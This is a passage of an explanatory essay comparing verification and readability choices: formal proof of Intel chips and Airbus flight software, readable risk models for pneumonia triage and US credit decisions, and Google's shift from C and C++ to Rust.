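According to *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015), Intel also runs a different kind of proof on every part of a chip, to check that the transistor-level design matches the code the designers wrote. If the code is wrong, the transistors will reproduce the mistake. Proving that the code itself is right is harder outside arithmetic, where specifications often consist of English text, diagrams and tables. Seger also warned that designs were growing faster than the capacity of proof tools.

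Even in the execution cluster, an operation may return a correct result and still leak data. After researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secret data from processors, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, looked for data left behind by earlier operations. They focused on operations whose specifications left part of the result undefined, because a proof of correctness allows anything to appear there, including another program's data. Symbolic simulation suited the search because it names every input, so engineers can trace each one to the output. Of about 2,000 microinstructions, 10.6% had such gaps and 2.2% failed the check, according to their slides. The failures revealed several previously unknown possible leaks.

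Recent industry guidance still divides the work in much the same way. Workshop slides from Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, that cite material from 2025 recommend proof for pipelines and floating-point units, and mainly simulation and hardware-assisted testing for larger subsystems, such as groups of cores sharing memory. Firmware, the software built into a chip or device, is even harder to verify. In Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, researchers tried six existing verification tools on a set of firmware problems. For 41% of the problems, no tool succeeded without further adaptation.

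## Airbus flight software: proof in place of unit tests

Airbus has used verification tools to prove thousands of functions in its aircraft software correct, though related tools often fail on Intel's firmware. One reason for the difference is that Airbus controls how its programmers write the code. The proofs replaced unit tests, which run one small piece of a program at a time. Aviation authorities had accepted unit tests for years, so Airbus had to persuade them to accept proofs instead.

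### An expensive method with a good record

Since 1992 the main standard for airliner software had been DO-178B, which the industry bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote together. Under this standard, engineers turn the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for its software, then low-level requirements, then source code, and finally the executable program that the on-board computer runs. They must check the output of each stage by review, analysis or test. At Airbus, the low-level requirements describe individual functions, the short routines that make up a program. A unit test runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

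The standard also requires engineers to measure the coverage of their tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts when the aircraft is on the ground and the lever is down, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

Most of this work was manual. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbus engineers read low-level requirements written in informal pseudo-code, worked out test inputs and expected results by hand, and had colleagues review the tests. Verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing the software, more than twice as much as everything else. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects in the industry spent up to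 seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

Moy and Ledinot also reported that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since DO-178B appeared. That record excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement, and they noted that errors found in service tend to be in the requirements. Still, the method Airbus was replacing was expensive but had not been discredited.

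The cost of testing was growing with the software. Cousot (2007), whose research group built one of Airbus's tools, reports that the program in the main flight control computer grew from 130,000 lines in the first A340 version to a million lines on the A380. Mauborgne, in *ASTRÉE*, traces that tool to 2001, when Airbus was planning a very large aircraft and the cost of testing its software had become a problem. In a conference talk, Airbus (2004) predicted that it would keep using tests, but that tests alone would not meet all its future needs. Airbus wanted cheaper verification that was at least as thorough, so safety was mostly a constraint rather than the motive.

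### From a contract to a proof

The first proof tool was Caveat, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) tried it on existing aircraft code in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*. They wanted a tool that ordinary developers could use, and they insisted that proofs replace the most tedious and expensive tests instead of adding to them. Intel's engineers later also concluded that the savings came from replacing tests with proofs.

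Unit proof begins during design, when an engineer writes a contract for each function. The precondition states what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a function moves a control surface towards a target angle by at most 5 degrees at a time. Its contract might be:

- **Precondition:** `now` and `target` are both between −30 and 30.
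- **Postcondition:** the result is between −30 and 30, and differs from `now` by at most 5.

A programmer then writes the function in the language C:

```
int next_angle(int now, int target) {
    int step = target - now;
    if (step > 5)  step = 5;
    if (step < -5) step = -5;
    return now + step;
}
```

The proof tool starts from the postcondition and works backwards. Just before the last line, `now + step` must be between −30 and 30, and `step` must be between −5 and 5. The tool carries these conditions back through the two "if" lines to the start of the function, where they split into three cases. It then tries to prove that the precondition guarantees each one.

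| Position of the target | Result | Why the result is in range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 above `now` | `now + 5` | It lies between `now` and the target |
| More than 5 below `now` | `now − 5` | It lies between the target and `now` |
| Within 5 of `now` | `target` | The precondition says so |

The three cases cover all 3,721 pairs of whole-number angles. Without the precondition, the proof would fail, because if a surface were at 28 degrees and its target were 90 degrees, the function would move it to 33 degrees.

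A proof can fail because the code is wrong or because the tool is too weak to prove something true. When a proof failed, Caveat displayed what it could not prove, and the engineer could either derive an input that breaks the property or finish the proof by hand with the tool's help.

In one of the 1999 trials, a function calculated ten on-off outputs from 32 inputs, and at least one output always had to be on. Caveat proved this property for every combination of inputs, of which there are about 4.3 billion if each input is also on or off. Another function checked files before loading them into an on-board computer. One of its 20 properties was that it must reject any file with a name longer than 49 characters. Caveat proved all 20, and Randimbivololona and colleagues estimated that proof took about 20% less time than unit testing for code of this type. A software engineer could start using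 the tool after a week's training.

The engineers proved properties of the C code, but the aircraft runs the executable that a compiler produces from it. Unit tests had also covered the compiler's work because they ran the executable. With proof in place of those tests, Airbus had to check separately that the compiler's output preserved what the engineers had proved. It later adopted CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning.

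### Astrée and the problem of false alarms

Caveat's proofs depended on the program having no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, writing outside an array or producing a number too large for its storage. Such an error can overwrite other data and invalidate a proof about a function. Airbus had relied on coding rules, tests and reviews to prevent these errors. To prove that a whole program was free of them, it turned to Astrée, the tool from Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris.

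Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with a simpler description, such as a range, that is certain to include them. If *x* is between 0 and 10, then *x* + 5 is between 5 and 15, so dividing by *x* + 5 cannot cause a division-by-zero error. One calculation with ranges covers every possible value, so the tool never misses an error of the kind it checks for.

It may, however, warn about errors that cannot happen. Suppose *y* is a copy of *x*, and the program divides by 1 + *x* − *y*. The true divisor is always 1. A tool that records only that *x* and *y* are each between 0 and 10 calculates a range from −9 to 11, which includes zero, and raises a false alarm. Also recording that *x* and *y* are equal would prevent this, but recording every relationship between thousands of variables would take far too long, so the designers have to choose the relationships that matter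 for the programs they expect.

Astrée's designers tailored it to one family of Airbus programs. Software generates most of the C code in these programs from engineers' diagrams, and every program has the same form: it sets its starting values, then repeats a loop that reads the inputs, calculates the outputs, sends them and waits for the next clock tick. In 2003 Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight control code for one Airbus model contained no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to AbsInt, which sells the tool.

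Each new program still needed some adjustment. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris reported in 2007 on a program of about 200,000 lines and over 10,000 global variables. The tool's first run on it took about six hours and produced 467 alarms, many of them from a routine called SYNC. The program's main loop could run 3.6 million times, too many for Astrée to follow each pass, so when a variable's estimated range keeps growing from one pass to the next, the tool jumps to a wider range meant to hold for all of them. It did this too often in SYNC. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, it estimated an output between −1 million and 1.4 million. A second use of SYNC then widened the estimate to the largest range the computer could store, and Astrée warned of an overflow.

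The Airbus engineers copied the routine into a small program, reproduced the alarm and sent the program to Astrée's developers, who added a setting that made the jumps less frequent. This removed all the alarms related to SYNC and left 327 others, many of them from a single interpolation routine. The engineers could not ignore any of these alarms, because they were using Astrée to prove that no error could occur, and one real error may hide others.

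### Restricted programs are easier to analyze

Souyris and Delmas found in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Astrée was far more precise than general-purpose tools on the family of programs it was built for. That precision depended as much on the uniformity of the programs as on the tool.

Caveat also benefited from the way Airbus wrote code. The 1999 version could not handle recursion (functions that call themselves), pointers to functions, or aliasing, in which two names refer to the same place in memory. Aliasing would invalidate even the short proof above. If `now` and `target` were aliases, a line that changed `now` would also change `target`, and a tool that treated them as separate would reach a wrong conclusion. Coding rules for critical software in aviation and nuclear power already excluded all three features, so these limits hardly mattered.

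Loops are also difficult to verify, because the tool cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will repeat. The engineer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For a loop that fills an array with zeros, the invariant might be that every position reached so far contains a zero. Most loops in aircraft software are about that simple.

Proof tools can come to depend on such habits. By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, and Airbus wanted to replace it with Frama-C, a newer CEA toolkit for analyzing C. Caveat had been proving 96% of its goals automatically. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) reports that Frama-C proved less than half in early trials. Three CEA researchers worked through the failures on a set of real Airbus modules, and by 2016 Frama-C automatically proved at least 90% of the goals in every module and 100% in most.

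Analyzing less restricted programs takes more research. In *INS*, Delmas describes a project to extend Astrée to programs that run several processes at once, which required new models of how the processes interact and how the computer schedules them.

### How the authorities came to accept proof

DO-178B called for tests where Airbus wanted to use proofs, so the company had to present unit proof as an "alternative method of compliance". Wiels, of the French aerospace laboratory Onera, explains that authorities certify each type of aircraft separately and that manufacturers can negotiate departures from the standards, which are recorded in a Certification Review Item.

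*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes what the authorities needed to see. Airbus had to qualify Caveat as a reliable tool, which it did by running Caveat on representative cases and checking the answers. The authorities therefore accepted the proof tool itself based on tests. Airbus also had to show that properties proved about the C code still held for the executable. The hardest question was how to handle coverage.

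Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests run. If tests of every requirement leave some lines unused, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the lines should not be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so it can't reveal these problems in the same way. Airbus instead showed, partly by proof and partly by review, that its contracts described everything the code did.

Airbus "quietly introduced" the proof method for one critical A380 application, according to *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006). The change affected only the design phase and the checking of individual functions.

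In December 2011 RTCA and EUROCAE replaced DO-178B with DO-178C and published a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. According to the supplement, formal methods "might be the primary source of evidence" for many of the standard's objectives. Specialists from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Onera, including some who had negotiated the exception, helped write the new rules that made it general.

DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities:

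| Activity | What engineers must show | How Airbus does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | They have verified every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of a sensor | Proves each property and checks each assumption |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output | Uses the proof tool to look for missing cases, then reviews the contracts by hand |
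| Dataflow | Outputs depend only on the inputs named in the design | Compares the code's data flow with the design |
| Extraneous | The program contains no code without a requirement | Reviews the code by hand for parts that can never run |

The contract for `next_angle` would fail the second check because a function that always returned `now` would satisfy it, even though the control surface would never move. The engineer would have to state the exact result for each of the three cases. Even then, none of the four activities can reveal a requirement nobody thought of.

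### How much Airbus proves

Airbus used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. For years the savings were modest. In 2018 Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues wrote that Airbus had introduced proof and analysis tools "here and there", and that engineers were spending too much effort preparing inputs for them. Airbus then redesigned the whole process so that engineers wrote all low-level requirements in a formal language. A compiler turned each requirement into either a contract for the proof tool or the checking code for a unit test, so a team could prove one function and test the next without rewriting the requirements.

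Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. By 2018 it had not reached that target and had no definite productivity figures, though the team was confident of a 50% cut on its first two projects.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) covers the first two years. About 60 developers had used the process on three new products, after 12 days' training each. They had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them. About 10% of the functions needed hand-written loop invariants, and 2.3% needed an engineer to help finish a proof. Another 230 routines were in assembly language, which the proof tool could not handle, so the developers tested those. About 92% of the routines in the two languages combined had a proof. The authority had accepted the plans, and Airbus had made the process mandatory for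 all new software it develops in-house.

Some developers wrote the code before the contract, which makes the same mistake more likely to appear in both, as happened once at Intel. The figures also come from Airbus's own engineers, who did not compare the errors that proofs and tests let through. The safety record cannot show which method works better either, because no one had died from a wrongly implemented requirement under the old method.

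Airbus still tests its software above the level of single functions. The high-level requirements are written in ordinary language, which is too imprecise to prove the assembled program against. Unit proof also checks each function separately, so it can miss mistakes where the code of one function relies on a wrong assumption about what another does. Souyris and colleagues gave a further reason for keeping tests on real hardware. Airbus often develops new computers along with the software for a new aircraft, and software tests help find faults in the computers too.

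### Dassault and other users

Dassault Aviation began a parallel trial in 2004 on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The trial focused on robustness, or how the software behaves when its inputs are abnormal. Dassault had never tested this directly, because the tests would have been costly and inconclusive. Its engineers had instead argued by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred internal conditions, most of them limits on the range of a value.

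Frama-C proved about 85% of those conditions by abstract interpretation and the rest with theorem provers. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, as long as the manual argument, so it saved no time on the first release. But engineers had to repeat the manual argument for every release, whereas they could rerun the proofs, and Moy and Ledinot estimated that this saved about a person-month each time. That work used C generated from diagrams. *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software* (Ledinot and Pariente, 2006) describes an earlier attempt to prove safety properties of handwritten critical code.

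Other projects also used formal methods. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) reports that developers of control software for the Paris metro used the B method, which derives a program from its specification in proved steps, and that the American avionics company Rockwell Collins used automatic checking to validate requirements. In 2008 Astrée proved that a C version of the software that docked Europe's cargo spacecraft with the International Space Station had no run-time errors.

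Companies seldom publish their certification evidence, so it is hard to tell how many other aircraft manufacturers had followed Airbus by 2026. In 2020, industrial use of formal methods was still the exception, according to *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (Lecomte, 2020). Lecomte lists the reasons companies usually give, including untrained staff, the difficulty of fitting proofs into existing ways of working, and a lack of explicit market demand. DO-333 did not create that demand, because it allows manufacturers to replace tests with proofs but does not require them to.

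## Pneumonia triage and credit scoring: neural networks passed over for readable models

Airbus could replace tests with proofs because its engineers could state exactly what each function had to do. Nobody can write such a specification for predicting which pneumonia patients will die. A computer has to learn that from past cases, and doctors can at most read what it has learned and judge whether it makes sense. In the mid-1990s, an American research project rejected neural networks, which were among its most accurate models, because nobody could read them in this way. US lenders have long had a legal reason to prefer readable models. Neural networks were not yet the normal choice in either field, so they were passed over as a strong candidate rather than displaced as an established technology.

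### The pneumonia project

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They trained the models on 9,847 cases, using up to 46 facts such as age, breathing rate and blood test results, and tested them on the other 4,352.

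The researchers measured each model's error as the share of patients it expected to survive who had in fact died. If a model picked out the safest 30% of the test patients, about 1,306 people, and 13 of them had died, its error would be 1%. When the models picked out 30%, all their errors were below 1.5%. Whether they picked out 10% of the patients or 60%, their errors stayed within one percentage point of each other. The neural network did well, but so did logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and one of its rivals would take about 450,000 cases on average.

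The models differed much more in size. The network had about 600 weights and used all 46 facts, while the smallest model used nine facts and ten numbers. Cooper and colleagues considered the network's "black-box nature" a weakness, because people could not easily see what it had learned or add medical knowledge to it.

### Why asthma looked protective

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later explained why this weakness mattered. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

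Some invented numbers show how this misleads a model. For simplicity, suppose the patients are otherwise equally ill.

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary ward | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Without asthma | Intensive care | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 9,000 | 1,080 | 12% |

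Asthma raises the death rate under either treatment. But a model that predicts risk on arrival cannot use the treatment that follows, so it learns only from the combined totals for both treatments. In those totals, 65 of the 1,000 patients with asthma died (6.5%), compared with 1,110 of the 10,000 without it (11.1%). The model correctly learns that patients with asthma die less often. If doctors used it to decide who could do without intensive care, all 1,000 patients with asthma might go without it and face the 20% death rate, and 200 would die instead of 65.

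More records would not correct the mistake, because they would contain the same pattern. Testing the model on other patients wouldn't expose it either, since the hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. A model with the dangerous rule would even score better than one without it. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and that assumption fails here.

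The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the networks because of errors they did not know about. If pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake as well, but it had a single weight for asthma, which the researchers could change. In the network, the asthma input fed into eight hidden units and mixed there with the other inputs.

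This account comes from a participant writing two decades later, and the 1997 paper mentions neither the rule nor the decision. Nobody showed that the networks would have harmed a patient. Several of the same researchers, including Caruana, later argued for using a network. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues estimated that relying on their best network would mean admitting 43% of patients, compared with the 59% doctors had admitted. They estimated that this would save about $1.5 billion a year across US emergency departments, but stressed that the estimate needed further validation.

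### A model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1997 data with a generalized additive model, a type that statisticians invented in the 1980s. It calculates a risk score by adding separate terms:

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

The constant *b* represents the average risk, and each *f* is a curve that people can plot. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues instead built each curve from many small decision trees that used only that curve's variable. They added terms for the ten most useful pairs of variables, which people can view as heat maps. The finished model had 56 terms.

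The average risk was about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.197. In the model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, so an 86-year-old who is otherwise average has a score of −1.847 and a risk of 13.6%. If the asthma term subtracted 0.4 (an invented figure), the same patient with asthma would have a risk of only 9.6%. A doctor who saw the term could change it to +0.4, which would raise the risk to 19% without changing the other curves.

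Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a second task, they used nearly 4,000 variables to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
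|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models in sequence) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* did not include a neural network in its comparison, but reported that the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the pneumonia data. The additive model with pairwise interactions beat logistic regression by 0.014, closing roughly 70% of the gap. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as matching the best of those networks. The two descriptions are compatible because the 0.02 is rounded.

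Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap on another of the project's datasets, where a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match those in the 2005 paper, which predicted severe complications as well as deaths and used only 686 test patients. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.829 with half the training cases, and the researchers suggested that its method of selecting variables might have hurt its performance. Their rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. The wide gap therefore reflects one poor logistic regression result more than a loss of accuracy from using readable models.

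The plots exposed other problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, which left no patients in that range.

Reading the curves still takes judgement, because they show correlations and may change when another variable is added or removed. The data can't supply the correct value for asthma, so an expert has to choose one. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, far too many to check one by one. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the heat maps in such models are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret, and proposes restricting them to simple shapes. On six datasets, the restricted models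 were nearly as accurate as the unrestricted ones.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She called it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from understanding the results, which let it correct the data and try again.

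Rudin also opposed the usual compromise, in which developers keep the black box and add a second model to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and users don't know which. Even an explanation that predicts the right output may give the wrong reason. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may never use race, but race is correlated with both, so an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions well.

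Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. She reported that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes was equally accurate. She thought companies had little reason to offer such a model, because they would struggle to charge for it.

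Later studies of tabular data partly support her. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, found that readable models lost only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of AUC. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also questioned the assumed advantage of black boxes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an additive model beat XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, on one collection of datasets.

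But neural networks for tables have improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025), a comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that networks were the strongest single models on average when several versions of each model were combined. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network with over 50 million parameters, trained entirely on artificial tables. The network outperformed every other model on the same benchmark, and an enhanced version led all models from other developers by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a network can rank first while predicting only slightly better.

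Even a slight improvement can be worth having. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 2005 that each percentage point fewer pneumonia admissions would save $89 million a year. Rudin's opponents can fairly argue that rejecting a better model also harms people. However, researchers measure the improvement on records that may contain patterns like the one for asthma, and a model can gain accuracy by exploiting them. A hospital can't tell how much of a network's advantage comes from such patterns unless someone finds out what the network has learned.

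The strongest reply to Rudin concerns images and language. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels but not its subject, so a sum of separate curves, one for each pixel, can't recognise a dog. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that additive models do worse when the answer depends on combinations of many variables. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but thought designers could build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. The follow-up survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims only that simple, accurate models exist for "so many" real datasets, which leaves room for exceptions.

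### What hospitals accept

Hospitals have since accepted less readable models, mainly for medical images. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most were for radiology, and many relied on deep learning. Manufacturers provide evidence of how well these devices perform, and a radiologist can compare the output with the scan. A doctor can't check a risk score this way because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

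Doctors began using simple risk models early. The Pneumonia Severity Index, from the same period as the 1997 study, uses 20 facts about a patient. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources. Prior Labs lists clinical risk prediction as a use of tabular models and counts over 200 published applications of its own models across all fields, but these publications do not show that hospitals rely on the models in routine care.

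### Reasons for refusing credit

The pneumonia researchers chose a readable model voluntarily, but lenders are constrained by law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender who refuses credit to be able to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The purpose is fairness rather than safety, but the rule also favors readable models because a lender has to know why its model refused someone.

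A traditional scorecard makes this easy because it adds up points. Suppose an applicant needs 160 points and has 125:

| Item | Points received | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Payment record | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The lender can report the two largest losses, heavy use of existing credit and missed payments. In a neural network, the effect of one input may depend on the others. Suppose a network approves only people with both a high income and low debts, and it refuses someone who has neither. Changing only the income or only the debts would not change the decision, so a lender who checks one input at a time will find no reason for the refusal. SHAP, a common method for assigning contributions to inputs, would attribute the refusal equally to both. This convention is sensible, but it produces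 the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin distrusts.

The law therefore favoured scorecards without banning other models. Lenders also gave up little accuracy by using scorecards if simple models did nearly as well as complex ones on tabular data, as they did in the medical studies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces these rules against many lenders, addressed AI in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024). The bureau publishes sample forms with common reasons for refusing credit. According to the bankers' association ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), lenders may not tick a reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason.

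The duty to give reasons still applies in 2026. It comes from the act and Regulation B, so it survived the CFPB's withdrawal of many guidance documents in 2025. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns adverse-action notices. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau told lenders in a circular of 5 May 2026, numbered 2026-03, that an "uninterpretable" model is no excuse. This trade column may have confused that circular with a very similar one, numbered 2022-03, that the bureau issued in May 2022.

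The July changes also removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, which was another reason to examine a lending model. In *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*, Steptoe expects state authorities and private lawsuits to take over some of the enforcement. In 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

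That settlement also shows that some lenders already use such models, but much of the mortgage market is changing slowly. In November 2026, the trade site that published Liput's column reported that the classic FICO credit score faced retirement in 2028 and that its planned successor was another FICO score.

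## From C and C++ to memory-safe languages

US lenders must be able to explain why they refused someone credit, but no comparable law requires software companies to use a particular programming language. For decades, most of them wrote operating systems, browsers and other demanding software in C or its descendant C++. Both languages let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers exploit such errors to steal data or take over a computer. Since about 2019, Google and other companies have written much of their new code in memory-safe languages, whose rules prevent most of these errors. The main choice for low-level software is Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015.

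### A memory error, and how Rust rejects it

This C++ fragment makes a list of three prices, notes where the first one is in memory, adds a fourth price and prints the first:

```
std::vector<int> prices = {10, 20, 30};
int *first = &prices[0];
prices.push_back(40);
std::cout << *first;
```

The list has room for only three numbers. To add a fourth, the program copies the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old block, but `first` still points to the old one. The last line may well print 10, in which case a test would pass. But if the program has since stored something else in the old block, the line reads that instead. An attacker who can choose what is stored there may be able to control what the program does. Programmers call this error a use after free. Another common memory error is an out-of-bounds access, such as reading the tenth item of a three-item list.

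The same fragment in Rust looks almost identical:

```
let mut prices = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &prices[0];
prices.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

Rust's compiler rejects it. In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, which must not outlast the value. At any moment a value may have either any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it. Here `first` is a read-only reference that the last line uses, and `push` has to change the list before that line runs. The compiler finds the conflict without running the program. The programmer can fix it by printing the price before adding the new one.

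The rule is stricter than it needs to be. If the list had spare room, adding a price would not move it and the C++ version would be harmless, but Rust would still reject the program. Astrée raised false alarms at Airbus for the same reason. The compiler also can't always determine in advance which list position a program will use, so Rust adds checks that stop the program if the position is out of bounds, which means a memory-safe program can still crash.

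### What "unsafe" blocks leave unchecked

Some necessary operations, such as calling a C library or writing to a hardware address, can't satisfy these rules. Programmers put them in a block marked `unsafe`. The compiler still applies most of its checks inside the block, but it does not check whether raw memory addresses are valid or whether the C library works correctly. Rust's guarantee is therefore conditional. If all the unsafe code is correct, the rest of the program cannot cause a memory error. Because the blocks are marked, reviewers know where to look. They contain about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

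Rust's standard library also contains unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several errors in it, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger. In some cases the library had relied on the user's code being correct. The compiler has faults too. When Anthropic asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is sound, Claude found a five-line safe program that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

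### Why C and C++ lasted

Programmers knew about memory errors long before Rust. The Morris worm, which disrupted the early internet in 1988, spread partly through an out-of-bounds write. Java, released in 1995, prevented such errors, but it relies on a garbage collector, a part of the running system that looks for memory the program no longer needs. The collector uses extra memory and can interrupt the program at awkward moments, so Java could not replace C in device drivers or the core of an operating system, where programmers need direct control over memory and hardware. Vander Stoep describes Java and Kotlin, a related language, as complementary to C and C++ in Android, and Rust as a direct alternative.

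Companies also had millions of lines of working C and C++ and engineers who knew how to maintain them. They kept using these languages and patched memory errors, made them harder to exploit, and searched for them with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google wrote in 2024 that each approach had helped but brought continuing costs, and that researchers still found vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

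### Android's results

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, because memory errors were becoming more expensive to manage. In 2019, these errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). The share fell to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The number of memory errors also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share didn't fall merely because other flaws multiplied. Rust accounts for only part of the decline, since new code in Java and Kotlin is also memory-safe and Google was making its old C and C++ safer at the same time.

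Vander Stoep also reported that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google fixed the Rust bug, an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder, before release.

A rate estimated from a single case is uncertain. By the earlier arithmetic for tests with one failure, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7 cases, or 0.95 per million lines. That is still about a thousand times lower than the figure for C and C++.

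The age of the code matters too. Much of the Rust is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's model of how long flaws survive is

share still undiscovered after *t* years = e^(−*t*/*L*)

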